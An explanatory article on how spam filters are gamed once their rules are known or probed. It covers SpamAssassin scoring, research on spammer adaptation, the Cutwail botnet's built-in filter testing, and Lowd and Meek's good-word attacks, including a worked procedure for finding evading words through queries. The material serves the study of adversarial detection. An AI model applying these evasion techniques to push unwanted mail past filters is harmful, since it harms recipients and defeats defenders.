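# How spam filters, CAPTCHAs, search ranking and AI checkers are gamed once their rules are known

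## What is a disclosed detection rule, and who adapts to it?

A detector is any procedure that accepts, rejects or ranks submissions based on features it can measure. Examples include spam filters, CAPTCHAs (the puzzles websites use to tell people from programs), search ranking systems, and checkers that estimate whether an AI wrote a text. Each applies a detection rule, which consists of the features it measures, the weight it gives each feature, and the threshold at which the verdict changes. The defender is whoever runs the detector. An adversary is anyone who changes a submission to get a better verdict than it deserves. Most people whose mail or web pages pass through a detector are not adversaries.

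Detectors rarely measure what the defender cares about. No program can tell from an email whether its recipient wanted it, so a spam filter looks for things that tend to go with unwanted mail, such as forged headers or a subject line full of exclamation marks. Such a stand-in is called a proxy, and it works as long as senders keep writing as they did when the defender chose it. Deploying the detector gives them a reason to write differently. They can learn what to change from disclosure, which means making part of the rule known, or from probing, which means submitting test cases and watching the verdicts. Because probing works even when nothing is published, people can easily blame publication for damage that deployment or probing caused.

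### Scores and thresholds

SpamAssassin, an open-source spam filter that the Apache Software Foundation distributes, is a convenient specimen because its standard rules and scores are public. It runs a long list of small tests on each message, and every test carries a score. The filter adds up the scores of the tests that match and, as Apache SpamAssassin's *Adjusting Rule Scores* explains, declares the message spam if the total equals or exceeds a threshold. In symbols, let $x_i$ be 1 if the message has feature $i$ and 0 if it does not, let $w_i$ be the score of that feature, and let $t$ be the threshold. The message is spam when

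$$w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n \ge t.$$

Apache SpamAssassin's default threshold for marking a message as spam is 5.0. Its manual, *Mail::SpamAssassin::Conf*, calls that setting "quite aggressive" and suggests 8.0 or 10.0 for an internet provider with many customers. Scores can be negative, so signs of good mail can offset signs of spam. In the published weights, *SpamAssassin score file*, the "dear friend" test adds between 1.8 and 2.7 points, depending on which other parts of the filter are running, and the test for replica watches adds between 3.2 and 4.1. According to the project's *How are the scores assigned?*, a perceptron, a very simple neural network, sets most of these scores by fitting them to a large body of mail to keep errors low.

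A false positive is a legitimate message that a spam filter marks as spam, and a false negative is a spam message that it lets through. In an example from Apache SpamAssassin's *FP%/FN% Percentages*, a filter that flags 2 of 1,500 legitimate messages and misses 30 of 1,000 spam messages has a false positive rate of 0.13% and a false negative rate of 3%. Raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate but raises the false negative rate. Most people mind losing a real message far more than seeing an unwanted one, and jmason.ie's *SpamAssassin 'required_score' Thresholds and Accuracy* gives this as the reason for choosing a threshold that makes false positives much rarer than false negatives.

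Suppose a message advertising watches links to a newly registered web domain (2.1 points), promises the buyer's money back (1.8) and has a subject line in capitals (1.4). The total is 5.3, so the filter marks it as spam. A sender who knows the scores can see that the message is only 0.3 points over the threshold and that removing any one of the three features would get it through. An older domain costs money and the money-back promise helps sell watches, but retyping the subject line costs nothing. The sender therefore retypes it, and the message passes at 3.9 with the same offer. In general, the adversary looks for the cheapest altered message that scores below $t$ and still does its job. Which message is cheapest depends on the sender's costs, not on the filter's weights.

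The defender could lower the threshold to 3.9 and catch the message again, but the filter would then also reject every legitimate message that scores between 3.9 and 5.0, which makes small evasions hard to counter.

However, the example makes evasion look easier than it was for a typical spammer. In one test summary that Apache SpamAssassin distributes, for a set-up with network lookups on and the trained word filter off, the average spam message scored 11.9. Its sender would have had to remove about seven points to get below the default threshold, which probably means changing several features, including some that the spammer's business depends on. At that threshold, the filter missed 17.2% of spam and flagged 0.6% of legitimate mail. A spammer who knew none of the scores could have started by copying the messages it missed.

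### How much of the rule a sender can know

At one end of the scale, the defender publishes the code and the weights. Anyone can download SpamAssassin's current rules and scores, install the filter and test drafts on it in private, for free and as many times as they like.

The published rule may not be the rule in force, because SpamAssassin administrators can move the threshold and change individual scores. *Adjusting Rule Scores* advises medical organisations to lower the scores of drug-related tests, and mortgage brokers to lower the scores of tests for mortgage and debt. SpamAssassin also learns word statistics from the mail at each site, and those statistics are not in any public file. A spammer who gets a message past a default installation has therefore learned a lot about a given company's filter, but not everything.

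A defender can also publish policy without weights. The SpamAssassin project also does this, in *Some Tips for Legitimate Senders to Avoid False Positives*, which advises senders to write in normal conversational language, to avoid invisible text and broken HTML, and not to add a disclaimer that the message isn't spam, because only spam needs one. Senders learn what to change but not how much they need to change. The watch seller would know three things to avoid, but not that avoiding one would be enough, and so might drop the money-back promise unnecessarily.

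Spammers can also learn from visible scores. SpamAssassin can list a message's total score and the tests it matched in the message header. *Adjusting Rule Scores* reproduces one such header, which shows a total of 1.3 against a local threshold of 9.0 and names the six tests that matched. Because the weights are public, the total can easily be reconstructed. Three exclamation marks in the subject line gave 0.650, a body with HTML and no plain text gave 0.320, three lesser HTML tests gave 0.100 each and the word filter gave 0.001, which makes 1.271. A spammer can read all of this by sending mail to their own account on such a system. Even a total without test names would be useful, since the spammer could change one thing at a time and see how the total changed.

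A spammer who sees only the filter's verdict learns from each attempt only whether the message went to the inbox or the spam folder. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences for machine-learning systems, classifies adversaries in much the same way, by what they know about the model. A "white-box" adversary knows the model and all its parameters. "Black-box" adversaries do not, but some can submit a limited number of queries, some see the model's probabilities, some see only the predicted class, and some have the training data.

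Leaks can fall anywhere on this scale, because a leak can expose anything from one weight to the whole program. They differ from other disclosures because the defender does not choose what is revealed or when, may not know about the leak, and has explained nothing to honest users. The leaked rule may also be out of date.

A rule can become known without being published, through a leak, probing or a sensible guess. A published rule can also go unread, because only some senders benefit enough to spend time reading it. An afternoon spent reading a score file is worthwhile for someone who sends a million messages, but not for someone who sends one message to a landlord and, if a filter blocks it, won't know why the landlord never answered. These incentives alone suggest that the people who adapt to a published rule would mostly be high-volume senders, and that false positives would fall more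 heavily on everyone else.

### What counts as gaming

The watch seller's trick is an example of evasion, in which an adversary alters a submission to get it past an already built detector without changing its purpose. Carlini and colleagues likewise count an altered malicious program as a successful attack only if it still does its damage.

Poisoning is an attack on the examples from which a detector learns. Suppose (the numbers are again invented) that the word "meeting" appears in 2 of a filter's 1,000 spam examples and 100 of its 1,000 legitimate ones, so the filter treats it as evidence that a message is legitimate. A spammer then sends 250 junk messages containing "meeting", and the recipients report them all as spam. The word now appears in 252 of 1,250 spam messages, or about 20%, against 10% of legitimate mail. When the defender next retrains the filter on newer examples, "meeting"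 becomes evidence of spam, and the filter starts blocking office mail. The spammer needed to know how the filter learns, but not its current weights. Retraining is the obvious answer to evasion, but it also gives attackers a way to introduce poisoned examples.

Evasion and ordinary adaptation can each be further divided into gaming, which changes only the measured feature, and improvement, which also changes the quality that the feature stands for. The tips for legitimate senders include both. A sender who follows the advice to use a verifiable domain and staff an address for complaints becomes easier to trace and hold to account, which is a real difference between good bulk mail and bad. Rephrasing any sentence that triggers a test, as the tips also advise, changes the message's score but not how welcome the message is.

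Gaming in this sense isn't always dishonest. When the publisher of a newsletter that people asked for rewords a sentence to score below 5.0, the filter's verdict becomes more accurate, but the same edit by the watch seller makes it less accurate. A defender who looks only at the features can't tell the two edits apart, so disclosure can reduce false positives while increasing false negatives.

Some features resist gaming because faking them takes resources. The tips page describes Hashcash, a scheme in which the sender's computer does a substantial calculation for every message and the filter gives bonus points for proof of it. Knowing the rule does not reduce the computation required, which grows with the number of messages. The page also notes that the scheme would burden large legitimate mailing lists in the same way.

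The general tendency is called Goodhart's law. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, thinking of monetary policy, observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once policymakers rely on them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later supplied the wording that most people quote: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Exclamation marks, for example, predicted spam while spammers had no reason to avoid them. How quickly a proxy fails, and whether it fails completely, depends on how hard the feature is to change and how much people gain from a better verdict. The law also applies to unpublished rules, since people can discover a target for themselves.

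### Why a detector is not a cipher

Cryptographers settled the question of disclosure for ciphers in the nineteenth century. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist, set out six principles for military ciphers. Mrdovic and Perunicic (2008) summarize the second as requiring that the design not depend on secrecy and that its compromise not inconvenience the correspondents. In its modern form, Kerckhoffs's principle is that a cipher should stay safe even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The principle has held up well. Mrdovic and Perunicic point to the Data Encryption Standard, a public algorithm that was the American standard from 1977 to 2002 and was replaced mainly because its keys were short enough for modern computers to guess.

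A detector that fails once published was not necessarily badly made, because even a cipher that survives publication has to keep its key secret. A key is a small piece of random data unrelated to the content of the message. If it leaks, the correspondents can pick another and the cipher is as secure as before. Carlini and colleagues extend this to anything a defender keeps secret, which they say should be easy to replace and impossible for an adversary to extract by querying the system.

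A spam filter's weights are hard to replace and hard to keep secret. The defender can fit new weights, but they will tend to resemble the old ones because spam and legitimate mail still differ in the same ways. Every verdict also depends on the weights, so the defender can't avoid revealing some information about them. Most detectors have nothing else that could serve as a key, so the rule itself is the secret. In *Revisiting anomaly detection system design philosophy*, Ashfaq, Ali and colleagues criticize programs that watch computer networks for abnormal traffic because they rely on detection logic and features that an attacker can easily estimate, whereas a cipher relies on its key. Mrdovic and Perunicic proposed building a key into such a program, but Tapiador, Orfila and colleagues (2015), in *Key-Recovery Attacks on KIDS, a Keyed Anomaly Detection System*, extracted the key of another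 keyed detector with a small number of queries.

Part of the principle does carry over. Kerckhoffs told designers what to assume, without telling them what to publish. Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to testing. They say testers should assume that the adversary knows how a defence works, because a defence that withstands a fully informed adversary will also withstand an ignorant one, while the reverse does not follow. A defender can run that test and still keep the weights private.

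Keeping a detection rule private helps to some degree. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018) grants that a closed design makes a system harder to attack, but considers the gain limited because an adversary who adapts can get around it. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) distinguishes secrecy as the main protection, which it considers risky at best, from secrecy as one measure among many. Making evasion more expensive may be worthwhile for a spam filter even if it doesn't stop determined spammers, because a spammer who earns a fraction of a cent per message can't spend much on evasion.

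## Do spammers change their mail when filter rules are published?

The SpamAssassin project keeps a public history of its rules, so anyone with a dated collection of spam can check whether spammers reacted when a rule appeared. Justin Mason, a SpamAssassin developer, did this in 2005 after a discussion on the project's mailing list about how long a rule stays effective once outsiders can read it. He posted the result on his website, jmason.ie, as *The Life of a SpamAssassin Rule*.

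Mason picked a rule named MIME_BOUND_DD_DIGITS. An email with several parts, such as plain text and HTML versions of the same message, needs a string of characters, called a MIME boundary, to mark where each part begins. The sending program makes up this string, and people rarely see it. The rule matched boundaries in one format. In Mason's collection, which ran from January 2004 to May 2005, it matched 17.46% of the spam and no legitimate mail.

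A contributor, Bob Menschel, submitted the rule on 15 May 2004, and it entered the public code repository the next day. Ordinary users received it only in mid-September, with version 3.0.0, so for four months spammers could read the rule while most installations were not yet running it. Mason plotted the hits in each two-hour window and found the rule about as effective at the end of those four months as at the start. Its effectiveness declined very slowly after the September release, and in May 2005, a year after publication, it still matched a good portion of spam.

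He offered two explanations and called both speculation. He thought many spammers used pirated copies of their bulk-mailing programs ("spamware") and so couldn't get updates that would change the boundary. Evading SpamAssassin also may not have been worth the trouble, since a far larger number of gullible people were behind AOL's filters.

This is good evidence that a published rule can last, but little evidence of how long rules usually last. Mason chose a very successful rule to show that some endure, and he gave a graph of the decline but no figures. The rule also matched something most spammers could not change, unlike a subject line in capitals, because someone else had written their software.

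### Six filters and twelve years of spam

In *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution* (2010), Guerra, Guedes and colleagues ran six SpamAssassin releases, dating from 2002 to 2009, on the same 2,223,353 spam messages. The messages came from the Spam Archive, which Bruce Guenter had collected at trap addresses since 1998. The researchers used only the tests that examine the message itself. They switched off those that needed outside information, such as lists of known spam senders, because they couldn't recreate what those lists had contained in earlier years.

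They first counted how many of each release's new rules an average spam message matched. For five of the six releases, the count fell after the release date. The exception was the 2009 release, and they thought spammers had not yet had time to react to it.

They then compared how common each spamming technique was before and after SpamAssassin began to detect it. Most became rarer, some became more common, and the differences were large:

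| Rule | What it looks for | Share of spam before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSGID_OUTLOOK_INVALID | A faked Outlook message identifier | 23% | 1% |
| INVALID_DATE | A malformed date | 23% | 4% |
| SUBJ_ALL_CAPS | A subject line in capitals | 13% | 1% |
| MIME_HTML_ONLY | HTML with no plain text version | 28% | 18% |
| SUBJ_ILLEGAL_CHARS | Characters not allowed in a subject line | 1% | 5% |
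| HELO_DYNAMIC_IPADDR2 | A sending machine named like a home connection | 1% | 7% |

Most of the techniques that disappeared seem easy to give up. For example, a programmer can fix a malformed date once for everyone who uses the program. Five of the ten growing techniques that Guerra and colleagues list concern the name a sending machine gives when it connects to a mail server. Spammers in those years were moving to botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers, often in people's homes. This shift probably explains the growth better than the filter does. The use of illegal characters is harder to explain. It dropped after detection began, then climbed, and fell again only after 2008.

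Finally, the researchers recorded which releases would have marked each message as spam at the default threshold, and used a clustering algorithm to group the messages by that pattern. The algorithm produced four groups. The right-hand columns below show the share of each group that each listed release caught.

| Group | Share of all messages | 2002 | 2003 | 2004 | 2005 | 2007 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
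| "Classical" spam | 41% | 57% | 79% | 83% | 88% | 98% | 97% |
| Caught from 2007 on | 36% | 7% | 6% | 2% | 22% | 100% | 99% |
| Caught only by the 2009 release | 12% | 18% | 20% | 1% | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Mostly missed by all | 11% | 17% | 15% | 2% | 2% | 33% | 0% |

The second row suggests that spammers don't abandon everything a public filter detects. Spam of this kind became the most common around 2004, and the 2007 release caught practically all of it, yet it still made up almost half of the spam arriving at the end of the study. Classical spam, the sort that names Viagra without disguise, made up another fifth. So around 70% of recent spam belonged to groups that a free, three-year-old set of rules could catch on content alone.

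Guerra and colleagues conclude that a filter faces many spammers at different stages of development. Some adopt new techniques early, while others keep using old bulk-mail software because they know nothing better or believe it still works. Developers who tune a release to the latest spam and delete rules that seem obsolete may let older spam back in. The 2009 release dropped 253 rules, and the share of spam that the 2007 release would have detected better rose in 2010. The researchers suspect that some spammers had noticed the gap and gone back to an old tactic.

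They therefore propose combining old and new filters, for instance in an ensemble, which pools the verdicts of several classifiers. This could catch more spam, since the last row of the table shows that the 2007 release caught a third of a group that the 2009 release missed entirely. They left testing to later work, and their archive could not have settled the question because it contains only spam and so cannot show how much legitimate mail a combined filter would reject. If the filter rejects a message whenever any of its parts does, it will make every part's false positives, and developers may have deleted some of the old rules because they hit legitimate mail.

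### How fast spam changes

Guerra and colleagues built on a 2006 study in which Calton Pu and Steve Webb tracked the share of spam that matched each of 495 SpamAssassin tests over several years. For 48% of the tests, that share fell to zero or nearly so, which Pu and Webb called "extinction". For 13%, it held up through the end of the period, which they called "co-existence". They classed the other 39% as "complex" because the share fluctuated or combined the two patterns.

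Irwin and Friedman (2008), in *Spam Construction Trends*, repeated the exercise on 169,274 messages that had arrived in South Africa between 2003 and 2007. They got 51% extinct, 31% co-existing and 18% complex. The similar figures for extinction are less reassuring than they look. Pu and Webb had not published the procedure by which they told the shapes apart, so Irwin and Friedman had to invent one. For each test $s$ they added up the changes from month to month,

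$$c(s)=\sum_{n=1}^{M-1}\left|f(s,n)-f(s,n+1)\right|,$$

where $f(s,n)$ is the share of month $n$'s spam that matches the test and $M$ is the number of months. A test with a large total counted as complex. Among the others, those that kept matching spam, above all in the last months, counted as co-existing, and everything left over counted as extinct.

"Everything left over" includes tests that hardly ever matched anything. This must inflate the 51%, because rules that never worked are counted with rules that spammers learned to avoid. The procedure also ignores the date on which a rule was published, so it can't distinguish a technique that fell out of use after publication from one that was already declining. Irwin and Friedman call the comparison severely limited, since their monthly samples were less than a tenth the size of Pu and Webb's and the two studies used different versions of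 the filter.

Two years before Pu and Webb, Terry Sullivan had concluded that the volatility of spam was a myth. Guerra and colleagues summarize his work, which he presented at a conference at MIT in January 2004. Sullivan noted which SpamAssassin rules each of 2,500 spam messages triggered and applied principal component analysis, a method that replaces many correlated measurements with a few composite ones. One composite, which kept 70% of the information, stayed constant over time, while a second, which kept 16%, changed. The messages came from Thomas Juntunen, who had saved all his spam since late 2000, some 12,000 messages. Juntunen (2004) repeated Sullivan's conclusion to the developers of another filter, SpamBayes.

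Skip Montanaro (2004) objected that two composites that account for 86% of the variation in a set of messages need not catch 86% of spam, and that even 86% would fall far short of the 99% or more he thought a filter needed. A spammer also has to change a message only enough to get below the threshold, so the 16% that moved may have decided whether the mail arrived. Sullivan measured every message by the rules of a single release, so his data would not show a trick that those rules didn't cover.

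Other evidence suggests that most of a message can stay the same while the part that matters to a filter changes quickly. Most spam is meant to bring people to a website, and Webb (2006) reports that between 85% and 95% of the messages in a large spam collection contained a web address in all but one month over three years. But *Spam and the Ongoing Battle for the Inbox* (Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman, 2007) reports that filters trained on recent spam did much better than filters trained on mail even a few weeks old. It also reports that filters in general did about equally well on old and new mail, and it does not settle whether spammers were improving or only rotating through their tricks. An undergraduate project at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, *The evolution of spam and SpamAssassin* (2004), similarly found that SpamAssassin's effectiveness stayed about constant over two years in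 which both the filter and the spam changed.

### Publication, deployment or ordinary turnover

Guerra and colleagues attribute the decline after each release to spammers noticing that filters have detected a technique and dropping it. Some of the decline would have happened anyway, because developers write rules for the techniques they see most often, and a technique that is near its peak when someone writes a rule for it will usually be rarer a year later.

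The researchers checked which SpamAssassin release matched the most rules on each spam message. Every release except the oldest did best on spam from the year before it came out. The 2007 release, which they date to January, was the best one for more than 65% of the spam of 2006 but less than 30% of the spam of 2007. They take this drop as an indication that spammers adapted at once, but the developers had built the release from the spam of 2006, so it would have fitted that year best even if no spammer had reacted to its rules.

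That drop may instead reflect a change in how the archive collected spam. Wang, Irani and Pu, who studied the same archive in *Is Email Business Dying?* (2014), asked Guenter about a spike in its volume in 2006. He attributed it to a single trap that accepted mail to any address at its domain and was filling up with duplicates, and he shut the trap down after 2006. Guerra and colleagues say that spammers quickly abandoned some peculiarities of the 2006 spam when the new release appeared, but those peculiarities may have disappeared from the archive because the trap was shut down.

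Spam also changes for commercial reasons. *"In vivo" spam filtering* (Fawcett, 2003) describes how spammers sent huge numbers of advertisements for decks of "Iraq's Most Wanted" playing cards in April 2003. The campaign soon subsided, and the words peculiar to it lost most of their value as signs of spam without anyone having to evade a filter. A filter can also become less effective within minutes because it hasn't yet been exposed to a new kind of spam. Microsoft's *the dip* (2008) describes catch rates falling from 99% to 50% or less for five or ten minutes, sometimes longer, when a new sender started on a new type of spam, until the filter adapted.

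Spammers began giving up HTML tricks for disguising words months before SpamAssassin released rules against them. Pu and Webb saw spammers take up these tricks in 2003 and slowly abandon them from the end of that year, and they attributed the decline to filters. Guerra and colleagues consider this hypothesis confirmed, though they found that SpamAssassin's rules first appeared in version 3.0.0, which they date to June 2004 and Mason dates to September. Spammers may have read the development code, reacted to another filter, or dropped the tricks for unrelated reasons.

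Spammers probably react to other filters, because they responded in much the same way to one whose rules nobody had published. At Hotmail, Microsoft's mail service, Goodman and colleagues tracked a trick that replaced ordinary letters with their numeric HTML codes. It appeared in 5% of the spam sent there in 2003 and 0% in 2004. The trick was easy to detect, and spammers stopped using it shortly after Hotmail and others began detecting it. Meanwhile, a trick that was harder to detect, breaking up words with invisible HTML comments, rose from 7% to 15%. The same researchers say that some filtering techniques worked well on years of old mail, but that spammers adapted within a week of Hotmail deploying them.

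So rules can become less effective through deployment alone, and in the SpamAssassin data, rules were deployed and published together. An experiment could separate the two effects. Developers would write 200 rules from one month's spam and randomly assign them to four equal groups: one left unused, one run secretly on a large mail service, one published but not run, and one both published and run. Over the next year, they would count how much of the spam reaching independent trap addresses still matched each group.

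Suppose, using invented figures, that matches fell by 30% for secret, unused rules, 50% for secret rules in use, 32% for published, unused rules, and 55% for published rules in use. Turnover alone would account for the 30%. Deployment would have added 20 points, and publishing a rule already in use another 5. A before-and-after comparison of the published rules in use would show only the 55% drop, and a reader could easily attribute all of it to publication.

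None of these studies made that comparison. Mason saw almost no decline over four months, in conditions close to those of a published rule that few people run. Hotmail's rules were secret and heavily used, and spammers responded quickly. Together, these cases suggest that how widely a filter is used matters more than whether its rules are published, although the two filters differed in much besides secrecy. Getting past Hotmail's filter alone could give a spammer access to a vast number of mailboxes.

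### The case for open rules

SpamAssassin's reply to critics, *Wouldn't a secret ruleset work better?*, concedes that publishing the rules alerts some spammers. It says technically skilled groups track changes to the rules, including the gangs behind phishing, fraudulent mail that imitates banks and other businesses to steal passwords. But it says many other spammers don't. The project's favourite example is a rule that matches "My Wife, Jody", a phrase from a chain letter already circulating in the 1990s. The rule was public for years and still caught mail, because people who pass on chain letters copy them word for word.

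Other rules are hard to evade without money or skill, even for spammers who know them. Some match side effects of a particular spamware program. After such a rule is published, the program's author has to notice it, rewrite the program and release a new version, which spammers then have to install. The SpamAssassin project says this can take several months, and that many spammers keep using old versions for years. Mason's boundary rule fits this description well, but it is the only measured case the project offers.

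The project also claims that publishing rules improves them. Rules that look excellent to their author often have weaknesses that show up only when other people run them on their own mail, and a secret rule would never get that scrutiny. A rule that hits no legitimate mail in one collection may well hit some in another, so part of the benefit is fewer false positives. The project doesn't quantify the benefit.

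Its last argument is that secrecy fails anyway, and its evidence is an episode involving AOL, then a very large provider with an unpublished filter. Around that time several free programs, including Vipul's Razor, DCC and Pyzor, let mail servers share fingerprints of the messages they received. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code computed from the text. If the same fingerprint turns up at thousands of sites, the message is bulk mail. Spammers began adding random text, known as a hashbuster, to each copy to give it a different fingerprint. The SpamAssassin developers assumed that the free programs were the target.

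Mason then found the manual for Send-Safe, a spamware program, and described it in a 2004 post on jmason.ie. The manual explained how to encode a message and put a changing tag at the start, so that everything after the tag differed from copy to copy. "If you want to get into AOL… use it," it advised. The manual didn't mention the free programs. AOL had been running its own fingerprint system, and the makers of Send-Safe had found a way around it without seeing the code.

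The manual is strong evidence about the target, because its writers had no reason to mislead paying customers. How they discovered what AOL was doing is less certain; the SpamAssassin developers supposed that they had sent trial messages to AOL accounts. By the project's own account, hashbusters appeared after the release of Vipul's Razor, so spammers could have learned from that open program how fingerprint sharing works and guessed that AOL did something similar. The project doesn't discuss this possibility. The episode shows that secrecy didn't protect AOL, though Razor's openness may have helped the attackers.

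### Spammers with their own copy of the filter

Reports that spammers studied SpamAssassin go back at least to 2003. That March, David Skoll, who sold mail-filtering software, told a mailing list that customers were seeing spam get past the filter, in a message quoted in a reply by Dave Williss (2003). Skoll thought that some spamware was inserting text to trigger the rules with large negative scores, which were meant to protect legitimate mail. If he was right, the spammers were directly using the published weights. The "good word attack" on filters that learn from mail is similar. But Skoll was passing on customers' complaints, and he asked whether anyone else had seen this. In October, Boing Boing's *Spam ecosystem breeding hardier UCE* (2003) stated flatly, also without figures, that spammers acquired all the filtering tools and adjusted their mail to suit.

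Much better evidence comes from *The Underground Economy of Spam* (Stone-Gross, Holz and colleagues, 2011), which draws on 16 servers the researchers obtained from the Cutwail botnet. At its peak in May 2009, Cutwail sent an estimated 46.5% of the world's spam. Its operators rented it to customers, who composed their messages in a web interface. Each control server ran its own copy of SpamAssassin, and the interface automatically tested every new template against it. The customer could then adjust the template until it passed.

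Mason's explanations for the slow decline of his rule don't fit Cutwail. Its customers weren't stuck with a pirated copy of an old program, and its operators did think SpamAssassin worth evading. The business had changed in the meantime. By 2006 Mason believed that the people selling pills and promoting shares had become customers of professional gangs, who disguised the mail for them. Under that arrangement one competent programmer can serve many incompetent spammers, so a published rule can lose much of its effect even if only a few people read it closely.

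It is less clear how much the copies of SpamAssassin helped spammers. The Spam Archive of the same years was full of mail that current SpamAssassin rules caught easily, so many spammers either lacked such a tool or didn't use it. A template that passes a default installation can also fail at a site with its own settings. Only about 3.5% of mail servers reported to Cutwail's machines that they had flagged a message's content as spam, but many servers accept a message first and filter it afterwards, so we can infer little from that figure.

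A local copy of the filter did not help spammers evade rules about where their mail came from. SpamAssassin's developers had argued that such rules are effectively impossible to evade even when everyone knows them, and the Cutwail records partly support this. The botnet's machines regularly checked whether they were on public blacklists, so their operators knew which ones were listed. Stone-Gross and colleagues found that about 75% of the machines were on at least one list within six hours of coming online, and 90% within about 18. The operators therefore had to keep buying newly infected computers.

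## Can a secret filter be worked out by testing it?

Cutwail's customers could test their spam in private because anyone can download SpamAssassin. A spammer facing a secret filter has to experiment on the live system, as the makers of Send-Safe presumably did by sending trial messages to AOL accounts. In simulations of two kinds of filter from the mid-2000s, a few thousand test messages, a small number for a spammer who sends millions, were enough to find words that would get half of the blocked spam through.

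### How a naive Bayes filter adds up evidence

The most popular learned filter of those years was naive Bayes. It starts from messages that people have already sorted into spam and legitimate mail, and counts how often each word appears in each pile. For a new message with features $X = (X_1, \dots, X_n)$, it works out how much more likely the message is to be spam than legitimate. Bayes' theorem gives

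$$P(\text{spam}\mid X)=\frac{P(\text{spam})\,P(X\mid \text{spam})}{P(X)},$$

and the same formula holds for legitimate mail. Dividing one by the other cancels $P(X)$. The "naive" part is the assumption that, within each pile, words turn up independently of one another. This is false, since "credit" and "card" tend to appear together, but it lets the filter multiply the probabilities of single words instead of estimating the probability of a whole message. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

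$$\log\frac{P(\text{spam}\mid X)}{P(\text{legit}\mid X)}=\log\frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{legit})}+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{P(X_i\mid \text{spam})}{P(X_i\mid \text{legit})}.$$

The first term is the same for every message. Each other term is the weight of one feature, positive if the feature is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in legitimate mail. The filter then compares the total with a threshold, as SpamAssassin does.

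In the earlier example, "meeting" appeared in 2 of 1,000 spam messages and 100 of 1,000 legitimate ones, so its weight is $\ln(0.002/0.1)$, or about −3.9. If "refinance" appears in 50 of the spam messages and one of the legitimate ones, its weight is $\ln(0.05/0.001)$, or about +3.9. (The absence of a word also has a weight, but for rare words it is tiny.) A mortgage spammer can therefore cancel out "refinance" by adding "meeting" to the advertisement. In this "good word attack", the spammer keeps the sales pitch and pads the message with words typical of legitimate mail.

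### Guessing the good words

In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek measured how much padding a spammer would need. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter, also known as logistic regression, on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had volunteered to label, using almost 290,000 features. Both filters add up feature weights, but naive Bayes calculates each weight from that feature's own counts, while maximum entropy fits all the weights together to separate spam from legitimate mail. With both filters set to reject 10% of legitimate mail, maximum entropy missed 31% less spam. That rejection rate is high partly because volunteers mislabelled messages. In a brief trial at 5%, the filters were more vulnerable to the attack.

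The raw weights of two different filters aren't comparable, so Lowd and Meek rescaled each set so that the median blocked spam message scored 1 above the threshold. On this scale, adding a word with a weight of −0.01 moves that message 1% of the way to the inbox, and adding any list of words whose weights sum to −1 gets half of the blocked spam through. The maximum entropy filter was more accurate than naive Bayes but also more vulnerable to a single feature, since the one most helpful to spammers had a weight of −0.63, compared with −0.13 in naive Bayes.

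They first simulated a spammer who gets no feedback. Adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, probably because so many spammers were already using them. Adding the most common English words worked, but it took between 845 and 2,110 of them. Words that are frequent in ordinary text and rare in spam worked much better, and a spammer can find them by comparing public collections of the two. With the best list of such words, the spammer needed to add 112 to get past the naive Bayes filter and 149 to get past the maximum entropy filter.

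Those two figures make guessing look a little easier than it is, because they come from different word lists. The list from Reuters news articles took 112 words to beat naive Bayes but 735 to beat maximum entropy. The list from old Usenet posts took 149 words against maximum entropy and 257 against naive Bayes. A spammer with no feedback would not know which list to use.

Whether guessing works also depends on the filter. In *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* (2004), Wittel and Wu padded one very short spam message with common English words and ran 1,000 versions for each number of added words through two free filters. SpamBayes accepted 943 of the 1,000 as legitimate with 100 added words, and all of them with 200. CRM114, which looks at sequences of words, caught every version. Random dictionary words also worked on SpamBayes, though it took about four times as many. This contradicts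 the Hotmail result. Wittel and Wu trained their filters on only 6,000 messages, so each word's weight may have depended heavily on which messages they used.

### One word apart

A spammer who can see a filter's verdicts can test which words make a message look legitimate. But most spam scores well above the threshold, so adding one such word usually doesn't change the verdict. Lowd and Meek's solution is to construct a message that is only just spam. The spammer takes a legitimate message and turns it into a spam message one word at a time, testing after each change. The verdict has to change at some point, and the messages just before and after that point differ by a single word, so both are probably close to the threshold.

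In this invented example, a filter marks a message as spam when its weights total more than 3. The spammer cannot see the weights or the threshold.

| Word | Hidden weight |
|---|---|
| refinance | +4 |
| mortgage | +3 |
| click | +2 |
| winner | +1.5 |
| thanks | −1 |
| attached | −2.5 |
| meeting | −4 |

The legitimate message contains "thanks", "attached" and "meeting", and the spam contains "refinance", "mortgage" and "click". The spammer deletes the three legitimate words one by one, and the filter still accepts what remains. Adding "click" brings the total to 2, which passes, but then adding "mortgage" brings it to 5, and the filter rejects the message. After five tests, the spammer has one message that is barely legitimate ("click") and one that is barely spam ("click mortgage").

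From here, each candidate word takes one test. Adding "meeting" to the barely spam message lowers its total to 1 and the filter accepts it, so "meeting" must be a good word. Adding "attached" instead brings the total to 2.5, and the filter accepts that message too. "Thanks" is also a good word, but the test doesn't reveal it because the word is too weak: the total is still 4 and the filter blocks the message.

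The spammer can also use a bad word to rank good words by strength. Adding "winner" to the barely legitimate message turns it into spam, so "winner" must have a positive weight. Adding it to "click mortgage" raises the total to 6.5. "Meeting" can still bring that total below the threshold but "attached" no longer can, so "meeting" is the stronger word.

Lowd and Meek tested both procedures with a dictionary of 23,000 words. The simpler one stops once it has found enough good words of any strength, and the other keeps looking for the strongest. The table shows how many added words it took to get half of the blocked spam through, and how many test messages it took to find those words.

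| How the spammer chose words | Naive Bayes: words | Tests | Maximum entropy: words | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best guessed list | 112 | 0 | 149 | 0 |
| First good words found | 59 | 3,083 | 20 | 4,262 |
| Strongest good words | 29 | 61,982 | 9 | 68,987 |

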